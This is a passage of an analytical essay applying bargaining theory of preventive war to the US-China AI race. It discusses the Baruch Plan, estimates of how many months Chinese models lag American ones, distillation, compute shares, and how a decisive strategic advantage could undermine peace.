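Broad claims about how many wars are preventive deserve suspicion. Governments that want a war for other reasons have an incentive to call it preventive, because that makes aggression sound like self-defence. Nearly every declining power can also find some trend to worry about. Japan was already fighting for an empire in China before its 1941 attack, which is often described as preventive and which followed an American oil embargo. Iraq's raids on Iran's Bushehr power plant were part of a wider campaign against economic targets, so not all of them should be counted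 as attempts to stop an Iranian bomb.

Peaceful cases matter as much as wars, because if leaders who chose peace were just as worried about decline as those who chose war, the worry cannot explain the difference between them. Bismarck, for example, had considered the arguments for fighting early but later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Bell and Johnson's approach helps because it includes pairs of states that stayed at peace, but it cannot show what their leaders were thinking.

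### How such wars end

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argued in *The Armed Peace* that if a commitment problem causes a war, the war should end only when fighting has solved the problem. Eliminating the opponent would solve it, but 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. In those wars, both sides signed a settlement that, on the usual account, they should have been unable to trust.

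One model treats war as a series of battles between which the sides can negotiate. Suppose each side would gain from a surprise attack. The victim could deter an attack by threatening a long and expensive war, but the threat is hard to believe because both sides would want to settle quickly after an attack. As fighting uses up resources, less is left to win by continuing, and threats to resist a new attack become believable. The two sides can then make peace, though both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

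This preserves the explanation but revises it. In the model, a large, rapid shift is not enough to cause war, because the size of the shift depends partly on the strategies the sides choose. In some cases there is also a simpler solution, which is a limited attack that removes the source of the shift. In 1981, Israel postponed the change it feared by destroying one Iraqi reactor, without needing to conquer Iraq.

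### Limited aims

In *Aims, Claims, and the Bargaining Model of War* (2019), Kenneth Schultz and Hein Goemans found that most territorial claims are limited, and that winning the claimed land would usually add little to a state's future power. They questioned the standard model, in which the two sides bargain over everything and the rising side takes as much as its new strength allows.

Limited aims can prevent a war that the model would otherwise predict. In the running example, the declining side expects 4.00 from fighting now and can count on only 2.80 after its opponent's chance of winning rises to 0.9. But if each side starts with half the pie and the rising side wants only another twentieth of it, the declining side would keep at least 0.45 of every pie, worth 4.50 in total, and would have no reason to fight however strong its opponent became.

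A defender can reply that states claim what they think they can get, so a weak state's modest claims are poor evidence of what it will want when it is strong. States also use power to gain things other than territory. Fearon's worry about Iraq and Kuwait concerned leverage over oil, which territorial claims would not reveal. I find the original objection persuasive for ordinary border disputes but much weaker for a contest over military superiority, where the states are competing for power itself. Even there, it matters whether the declining side expects to lose everything or to make some unwelcome concessions.

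### Forecast and diagnosis

The theory predicted refusals poorly in absolute terms even in a laboratory, where the researcher sets the size of the shift, the cost of fighting and how much the future counts. The evidence supports expecting a higher risk of preventive action when a hostile state is about to gain a lot of power, but not confidently predicting war. The nuclear cases suggest that serious planning, sabotage and limited strikes are more likely than all-out war.

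The theory is more useful for diagnosis, because it focuses on what the declining side would have left if the other side later broke its word. A good diagnosis also has to cover what the parties dispute and how each expects the other to use new power, since differences on these points seem to have determined which nuclear programmes were attacked.

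## The promises a leader and its rival would each have to keep

A security regime built on an AI lead needs promises from both the leader and its rival. If the lead is shrinking, the rival is the rising side, so its promise is harder to believe and the leader has a motive for preventive action. If the lead is growing, the roles are reversed.

### If the lead is shrinking

A rival that signs the rules while it is behind can demand more favorable ones once it has caught up. Its signature is weak evidence that it will comply later, because a rival that planned to break the rules would also sign to protect itself while it was weak.

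The rival may also refuse to sign. If the rules would keep it in second place and it expects to catch up in three years, it can do better by waiting. The leader then has to use payments or threats to make signing more attractive than waiting. The leader's threats become weaker as the gap closes, which gives it a reason to use its advantage early. Amodei's entente strategy faces this difficulty if the coalition's advantage is temporary.

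### If the lead is growing

In this case, the rival has reason to doubt the leader's promise to leave it alone and keep sharing the benefits of AI once it can no longer punish the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will without fear of punishment. The paper identifies two obstacles.

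One obstacle to making these promises credible has been called the power shift problem. How a country behaves while others can constrain it reveals little about how it will behave once they cannot. A penalty that looks large today may also look trivial later. Forfeiting a sum of money, for example, would matter much less to a country whose economy AI had greatly enlarged. Public promises have the same weakness. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain, and foreign governments can retaliate only if they still have the means.

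The other obstacle is the type shift problem. Officials leave office, and those who stay may change their aims as they get closer to dominance. Even a sincere government therefore cannot vouch for the one that will eventually hold the power.

A modest reassurance could be enough to keep a rival from attacking if the rival is unsure that the leader's advantage would endanger it. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to threaten other countries' survival. The rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary. Katzke and Futerman concluded in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when a state's survival is at stake, but that is too strong unless the rival is sure of the danger.

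Aschenbrenner's plan is an example of this case, because he would offer terms only once American victory was clear. Waiting makes the rival's promise easier to believe, since a rival that is hopelessly behind gains little by breaking the rules. But the same gap makes the leader's promise harder to believe.

### Four promises

| Lead | Who promises | What | When the temptation comes | What the other side does if it disbelieves |
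|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Rival | To obey the rules after catching up | Once it can demand better terms | The leader coerces, sabotages or attacks it now |
| Shrinking | Leader | Not to exploit its advantage while it lasts | At once, until the lead is gone | The rival hides its work, refuses inspectors and hurries to catch up |
| Growing | Leader | To leave the rival alone and keep sharing benefits | Once the rival can no longer punish it | The rival sabotages or attacks while it can |
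| Growing | Rival | Not to sabotage or attack the leader's projects | At once, until the leader is out of reach | The leader hides and protects its projects, speeds up, or strikes first |

The two promises in each case depend on each other. If a regime forbids preventive action but does not make the rising side's promise more credible, the motive to attack remains.

### The running example with a leader

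The running example began with two equally strong sides. Suppose instead that the leader would win a war today with probability 0.7. War still destroys a fifth of every pie, and δ is still 0.9. Fighting now would be worth 5.60 to the leader and 2.40 to the rival.

In the first case, the lead is shrinking. If the rival draws level in the next period, it can secure 4.00 by fighting from then on. That leaves up to 6.00 for the leader, so the rival can credibly offer as much as 1 + 0.9 × 6.00 = 6.40 today. The leader prefers this to the 5.60 it would get by fighting now, and peace can hold. But if the rival overtakes the leader and its chance of winning reaches 0.7, the best credible offer falls to 1 + 0.9 × 4.40 = 4.96, and the leader fights. The leader chooses war once the rival's future chance of winning exceeds about 0.61.

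With a bigger lead, the prospect of equality is enough to cause war. A leader that would win today with probability 0.9 expects 7.20 from fighting, more than the 6.40 that a rival that will soon be its equal can offer. Building a commanding lead before negotiating can therefore lead to war if the lead disappears quickly.

If the lead grows from 0.7 to 0.9, the leader can credibly offer the rival 1 + 0.9 × 2.80 = 3.52, well above 2.40. Even if the leader became certain to win, it could offer 2.80, because a war would still destroy a fifth of the pie and the leader would give up something to avoid that loss. Much more patient states would fight over a rise of 0.3, from 0.7 to 1, because it exceeds their threshold of 0.25.

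The offer fails if the leader could not only win for certain but also destroy only a twentieth of the pie in doing so. Its future fighting value would then be 9.50, and the most it could credibly offer today would be 1 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 1.45, less than the 2.40 the rival expects from fighting. With these numbers, a weak rival has more to fear from a leader that can win with little destruction than from one that is merely sure to win.

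### When the two sides disagree about the trend

These calculations assume that both sides know which way the lead is going. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that they will. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may well judge the balance differently. Donald Trump has insisted that the United States is leading China "and will continue to do so", but Beijing may not agree.

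Suppose the leader would win today with probability 0.7 and expects this to rise to 0.9, while the rival expects the odds to become even. The leader thinks it will soon be able to secure 7.20, and the rival thinks the same of 4.00. Together they expect 11.20 from a total of 10, so no lasting division can satisfy both. Yet neither wants to fight now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader values waiting at 0.9 × 7.20 = 6.48 or more, against 5.60 from war, and the rival values it at 3.60 or more, against 2.40.

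Shared optimism can therefore block a lasting regime without causing a war. The danger of war comes when events prove one side wrong, because that side then learns that it is declining and may have little time left to act. Better information could make this happen sooner.

Shared pessimism is more dangerous at the outset. If the leader fears that the rival is about to overtake it, and the rival fears that the leader is about to move out of reach, each has a motive to act first. At least one of them is wrong, so accurate information would help, but neither has much reason to believe an opponent who says it is falling behind.

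### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to give them up. Bernard Baruch, Truman's appointee to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. No country would be able to use a veto to protect violators.

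Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how only after an adequate control system was working and the parties had agreed on punishments. Baruch argued that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon.

Moscow would have had to make sacrifices much earlier, forgoing its own bomb, admitting foreign inspectors and revealing its uranium and thorium resources near the start. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process while giving up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made a similar complaint at the time. He thought the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific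 progress and of its ore deposits, and that Washington wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

The stages would have strengthened the American position before weakening it. The United States could have gone on making bombs while inspectors located Soviet mines and laboratories, information that would have helped anyone planning to bomb those sites. The leader would have been gaining power during that period, and Moscow had reason to doubt that the United States would carry out the later stages.

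Washington had reason to doubt the Soviet promise too, because the regime would have made it quicker to build a bomb after breaking that promise. Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. But once the new authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized a plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

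### The Soviet counterproposal

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months. It would have left each state to punish violators under its own laws and kept the Security Council veto. The United States would have had to disarm before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

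Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the real issue, inspection. Gromyko replied in August that only cooperation between nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, had already listed earlier weapons bans that had failed. He pointed out that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteriological weapons, but all the major states had gone on researching them, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*.

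The Soviet position on inspection later softened. In October, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. But documents from Stalin's papers, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Stalin agreed in November to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow would have kept its veto. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

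The order of concessions probably mattered more than the veto, which took up much of the debate. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war. Abolishing the veto would not have created an enforcer stronger than the great powers.

### Two forecasts of the American monopoly

The two governments also disagreed about how long the American lead would last. In September 1944, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But many American policymakers expected a long monopoly, and one war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and could not quickly exploit poor ore. Stalin thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional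 forces. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Both sides were optimistic, so neither had much reason to compromise. The early survey of Soviet ore would have tested Groves's belief. If it had found plenty of good uranium, Washington would have learned where the mines were and that its monopoly was likely to end sooner than expected. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that confidence in the American lead reduced calls for preventive war, and that credible information about Soviet progress might have triggered one.

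Some Americans wanted to use the US atomic monopoly while it lasted. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum threatening atomic attacks on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The government did not adopt the idea. The public was tired of war, and officials expected Soviet forces to respond to an attack by overrunning much of Europe.

### What historians dispute

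Historians disagree about whether Washington meant its offer. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, treats the offer as an early and serious attempt at control, while others think Baruch designed it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe find sincere believers among the experts who drafted the report on which Baruch based his plan, but conclude that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. They think the Soviet side also wanted publicity, along with information about the American programme.

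By one account, the early US-Soviet talks on atomic weapons had so many reasons to fail that better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. One historian has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. Historians also disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet atomic espionage damaged American trust.

These disputes affect how much the case can show about commitment problems. If Stalin wanted a bomb on any terms, or Washington never intended to give up its own, there may have been no deal that both governments wanted but could not trust each other to keep. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". That is equally consistent with Stalin being willing to disarm if he had trusted the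 other side and with his having no interest in disarming. The dispute over the sequence of concessions is better evidence of a commitment problem, because each government proposed that the other take the larger risk first and rejected the order that would have exposed it.

The comparison with AI is limited because the military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after an attack. The Soviet Union could therefore reduce the American advantage without building as many bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau for AI. Without one, a rival that catches up could fall behind again, and the two could alternate as the rising side.

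## Whether an AI lead shrinks or grows

The United States leads in AI, and China is its main rival. If the American lead is shrinking, China is the rising side, and if the lead is growing, the United States is. Recent estimates of the lead range from about three months to about eight.

### How many months behind

Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the trained parameters, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. The two comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But Amazon's Ergo is an American open-weight model, and the Chinese company Alibaba has kept some of its models closed.

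*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses its cybersecurity version. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) fits trends to data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on how long a task AI can complete. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government.

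| Estimate | What it compares | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | Early 2026, average | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Task length, open-weight and closed models | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, open-weight and closed models | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | Since 2023, average | 7 months |
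| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | 8 months |

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. A lag measured this way always rises between releases and drops at the next one, so a single reading is weak evidence of the trend.

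CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI used a method from school examinations, which assumes that a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). It then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

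The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model solved 97 per cent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which reduces the concern that it belongs to a government that would like to be ahead. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

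Even on a single index, the lag depends on which earlier model one uses for comparison. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, at 151.6. That is between GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November 2025, so the lag was either eight months or five. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends fitting smooth trend lines to both sides' scores instead. The margins of error are also wide. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 extends to 159.3, above its central estimate for GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

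Some comparisons show hardly any gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web pages (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). A week later, American and British government testers reported on its hacking ability, which matters more to a security regime than its skill at building web pages. In a set of 41 tasks, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while leading American models did so in about 20 (InternetUA, *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися*, 2026).

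### What public models leave out

All these figures cover models that outsiders can test. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in July that the American lead is larger once one counts the models still inside the labs. How much larger depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − rival's delay.

Suppose American companies hold a new model for five months before releasing it and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. If Chinese releases trail American ones by three months, the true lag is seven months. Safety concerns that delay American releases shorten the public lag, even though the Americans' best models are as far ahead as before. Keeping a Chinese model secret would lengthen the public lag. Outsiders cannot observe well how long either side holds its models.

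Benchmarks also compare one copy of a model with one copy of another, so a lead counted in months between models leaves out how many copies each country can run. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead in models at six to nine months but American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. With equally good models, the United States could run far more copies at once. Counting months also leaves out applications, which *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* names as the area where China is most likely to dominate, because China already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure.

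### Why leads shrink

A leader pays to discover what works, and its rivals can learn much of it for less. The oldest way is to read published research. Rivals can also study models with open weights, but between the United States and China, this now mostly helps the Americans, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models and American developers are free to study them.

In distillation, a follower puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which saves much of the trial and error behind them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff and the help Chinese engineers get from American models. They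 single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies could do something about it.

How much of China's progress is homegrown and how much is derived from American models matters for any plan in which the leader slows down. If it is mostly homegrown, an American slowdown would let China catch up quickly. If it is mostly derived, China's progress would slow too, because there would be fewer new outputs to imitate. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for overtaking, since a company at the front has nobody to copy.

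Imitation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. That would make sense if American companies block their public models from giving detailed help with attacks, because an imitator would then have few good examples to learn from.

Theft can transfer more than outputs can, including the weights and the methods behind them. Aschenbrenner worries about Chinese theft, but the United States may have reason to steal too. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, if China builds it first. Staff also carry knowledge in both directions. Wang notes that higher pay and better access to computing draw many Chinese researchers to the United States,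 and some later go home.

Followers also benefit as methods improve everywhere, because anyone who builds a given level of capability later can expect to do so more cheaply. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and came within two index points of it less than six months later. (Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.) This need not mean that Chinese engineers are more efficient, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* found no strong evidence of that in DeepSeek's models or in Kimi K2.

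### Why leads grow

Computing capacity is the leader's clearest advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Those shares leave out some smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, cited trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, but that is small compared with the totals.

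The amount of new capacity doubles about every nine months. If both countries' stocks grew at that pace, China would need about 25 months to reach today's American level. Chinese models trail by much less, which suggests that copying and efficiency make up most of the difference. The gap between models could widen if copying or efficiency gains became harder. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave nine months as the possible upper end of the gap and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

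Companies with better models earn more and can buy more computing capacity to build the next ones, which reinforces their lead. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company that gives its model away may never see.

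The other compounding force is AI that helps build better AI. Patell and Guest cite it as a way for a small initial lead to grow much larger. It favours the leader most when the leader keeps its best models internal. A company that sells its newest model also sells it, directly or through intermediaries, to its rivals' engineers, whereas holding the model back for six months gives its own researchers a better assistant than anyone else has during that time.

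### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind looked for such an effect in its own work and reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and more organisational investment.

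In an interview at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could do a growing share of the work while the overall pace stayed the same. Or the effect may have become visible only after the October study. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, though the company chose both the index and the question.

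A more controlled test points to real gains in one part of research. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and to 24 recruited experts. The models chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If computing limits how many experiments a lab can run, choosing them this well has much the same effect as adding chips.

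This result does not show that whole labs now move 2.3 times as fast, because the eight bounded tasks leave out much of what a lab does, including deciding which problems to work on and running very large experiments. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet do the job (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

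Public data show some recent acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024. Between April and November 2026 it rose from 159 to 174, a rate of about 27 points a year. Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, and more computing power would produce the same rise as better AI researchers. Still, this is what one would expect early on if AI progress had begun to speed up further progress.

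### The same lag can mean a wider gap

Suppose that the leader's capability doubles every *D* months and that the rival reaches each level *k* months later. If L(t) is the leader's capability in month t and F(t) is the rival's, then

L(t) = 2^(t/D)

F(t) = L(t − k).

With a lag of six months and a doubling time of twelve, the leader starts at 1.00 and the rival at 0.71, a difference of 0.29. Two years later the leader is at 4.00 and the rival at 2.83, a difference of 1.17. The lag is still six months, and the ratio is still 1.41.

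The ratio equals 2^(*k*/*D*), so it changes only if the pace changes. The table shows how that could affect bargaining if each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of the two sides' combined capability. It assumes a constant lag of six months and that each pace has lasted at least that long.

| Leader's doubling time | Leader's capability relative to rival's | Leader's chance of winning |
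|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 0.59 |
| 6 months | 2 times | 0.67 |
| 3 months | 4 times | 0.80 |
| 1 month | 64 times | 0.98 |

The leader's chance of winning rises by about 0.40 from the first row to the last. If that rise happened suddenly, it would be well above the threshold of 0.25 for very patient sides in the running example. A rival can therefore stay the same number of months behind and still be the declining side. If the doubling time instead lengthened from 6 months to 24, the leader's chance would fall from 0.67 to 0.54, and the rival would be the rising side even though the gap in months had not changed.

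AI capability has no single unit, and not every measure of it doubles. On Epoch AI's index, steady progress is a straight line, so a constant lag produces a constant gap in points, and nobody knows how large a gap it takes to win a cyber conflict. Task length does double, and Mozilla estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months, which at the closed models' pace means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But Mozilla also estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months and then pull ahead, which is hard to believe because they owe part of their progress to copying. Still, the calculation shows how much the forecast depends on assuming a fixed lag.

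### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Two economies that grow at the same fixed percentage keep the same shares of their total output. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) that advanced AI could change this by making growth speed up. A country slightly further along would then always be growing faster than the others, and could eventually produce nearly all of the world's output without taking anything from them by force.

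A simple curve with this property is 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula would reach infinity. Physical limits would stop growth before then. Suppose two countries follow this curve six months apart. Five years before the leader's date T, the leader produces 1.1 times as much as the follower. Six months before T, it produces twice as much, and one month before T, seven times as much.

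The argument holds only if the follower stays behind by a constant interval while growth becomes extremely fast, but the forces that shrink leads work against that. The follower would gain more from copying the leader's new machines and methods than from copying anything that exists today. Foreign firms could also buy them, unless the leader refused to sell and gave up the profits. Growth also has to continue for several doublings after the leader pulls away, so an early shortage of energy, minerals or factories would end it before the leader's share of output had risen much.

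The present AI leader is weakest in physical production. If AI software spread quickly and factories became the bottleneck, China could outgrow other countries because it has the larger industrial base. CNAS makes the related point that a state with artificial general intelligence would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, and might sometimes fail. Davidson's argument is stronger as a warning that a country could become dominant without conquest than as a reason to expect that whoever has the best model this year will do so.

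### Which side is rising

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones show no clear trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap at 9.8 months, in December 2024, and finds that it later shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses different tests, found the smallest gap in January 2025, just a month after the first paper's widest. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models' lag in hacking fell from between six and ten months in early 2025 to between four and seven, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in an earlier estimate and at four in 2026. The lag probably shrank during 2025 and has changed little since.

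With China's lag roughly constant, whether the US lead grows or shrinks depends mainly on how fast AI progresses. If the recent acceleration continues and AI does more of the research, the lead will probably grow, helped by the United States' larger stock of computing power and its unreleased models. If progress slows, or if China can keep copying while it builds its own chips, the lead will probably shrink. Growth looks somewhat more likely over the next year or two, but the evidence for self-reinforcing progress is only months old. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), Lambert and Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, who both follow these measurements closely, stressed how unsure they were about where things were heading.

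The US and Chinese governments can both reasonably be optimistic before they know whether the lead will shrink or grow. US officials can cite CAISI's eight-month gap and unreleased models, while Chinese officials can cite Stanford's 2.7 per cent gap and their country's factories. Washington and Moscow were likewise both optimistic in 1946.

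## Rapid AI progress, decisive advantage and preventive action

In Powell's model, peace fails when the payoff one side can expect from fighting is about to rise by more than the bargaining surplus. Rapid AI progress could greatly increase that payoff. It could also leave less time for bargaining, change how much a conflict destroys and increase the total that the two sides divide.

### Less time to compensate the declining side

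If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its capability and the rival stays six months behind, the leader's chance rises from 0.59 to 0.80 as the doubling time of its capability falls from twelve months to three. Such a rise is more dangerous when it happens quickly, because the declining side has little time to collect concessions.

The table uses the running example, in which two sides start equally strong, war destroys a fifth of the pie, and both sides discount the future by a tenth a year. The rising side's chance of winning a war increases steadily, and until it stops increasing, that side gives the other the whole pie.

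| Time the shift takes | Share of the total value the declining side collects first | Highest final chance of winning that still allows peace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 34% | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 19% | 0.93 |
| 6 months | 5% | 0.79 |
| 1 month | 1% | 0.76 |

Peace can hold through a four-year shift in power even when the rising side ends up certain to win a war, but if the shift takes six months, peace fails once that side's final chance of winning exceeds 0.79.

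These figures assume that the payments start immediately. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms lasted from November 1969 to May 1972. At that pace, a two-year shift in power would be over before negotiators signed anything. An interim deal could come sooner, but it would have to transfer something valuable at once.

### Cheaper ways to attack

A war between nuclear powers would destroy a great deal, and in the model this makes peace easier to keep. If both sides are very patient, one side's chance of winning has to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause a war, where *d* is the share of the pie that war destroys. If war destroys half the pie, the threshold is 1, and a probability can't rise by more than 1.

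Sabotage may destroy much less. Suppose a cyberattack on data centres destroys 2 per cent of the pie but has a 5 per cent chance of escalating into a war that destroys 90 per cent. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.064, mostly from the risk of escalation. If that risk were 25 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.24. A government choosing whether to attack would therefore care more about how the other side might respond than about the direct damage.

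Better cyber tools could lower the risk by making attacks more precise and easier to deny. But attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less, as Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

### Whether a larger pie helps

AI could make both countries much richer, which seems to give them more to lose by fighting. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to very fast technological change, argues that the benefits are probably large enough that some way of dividing them would leave everyone better off than war would.

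Growth alone does not change the declining side's choice. If every pie doubles, so do the values of fighting. In the running example, the declining side would then expect 8.00 from war and be offered 7.04, instead of 4.00 and 3.52, so it would still fight.

Growth that arrives after the shift makes peace harder. If every pie from next year on is ten times as big, fighting now is worth 0.4 × 91 = 36.4 to the declining side, because victory would give it a claim on the bigger pies too. The best credible offer is 1 + 0.9 × 28 = 26.2. The shortfall rises from about 5 per cent of the total to 11 per cent, because this year's pie, the only one the rising side can give away in full, is now a small part of that total.

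The result reverses if fighting would prevent the growth. A war that left every pie at its present size would be worth only 4.00 to the declining side, compared with 26.2 from peace. The optimistic argument therefore depends on whether the winner could still have the AI boom. After a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, the boom might not come for years. After successful sabotage of one country's project, the boom might only be delayed, or the saboteur might have it instead.

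The essay recommends sharing power as well as benefits, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. This limits how much growth can help, since a country can become ten times richer and still have less control over its own security. Growth should make compromise easier when governments mainly want prosperity, but it helps much less when each mainly wants to be safe from the other.

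### Why a decisive advantage is a special case

Most shifts in power leave the declining side with some leverage, since even a much stronger opponent would rather concede a little than fight a war. A decisive strategic advantage removes most of that leverage, because its holder could win with little loss to itself.

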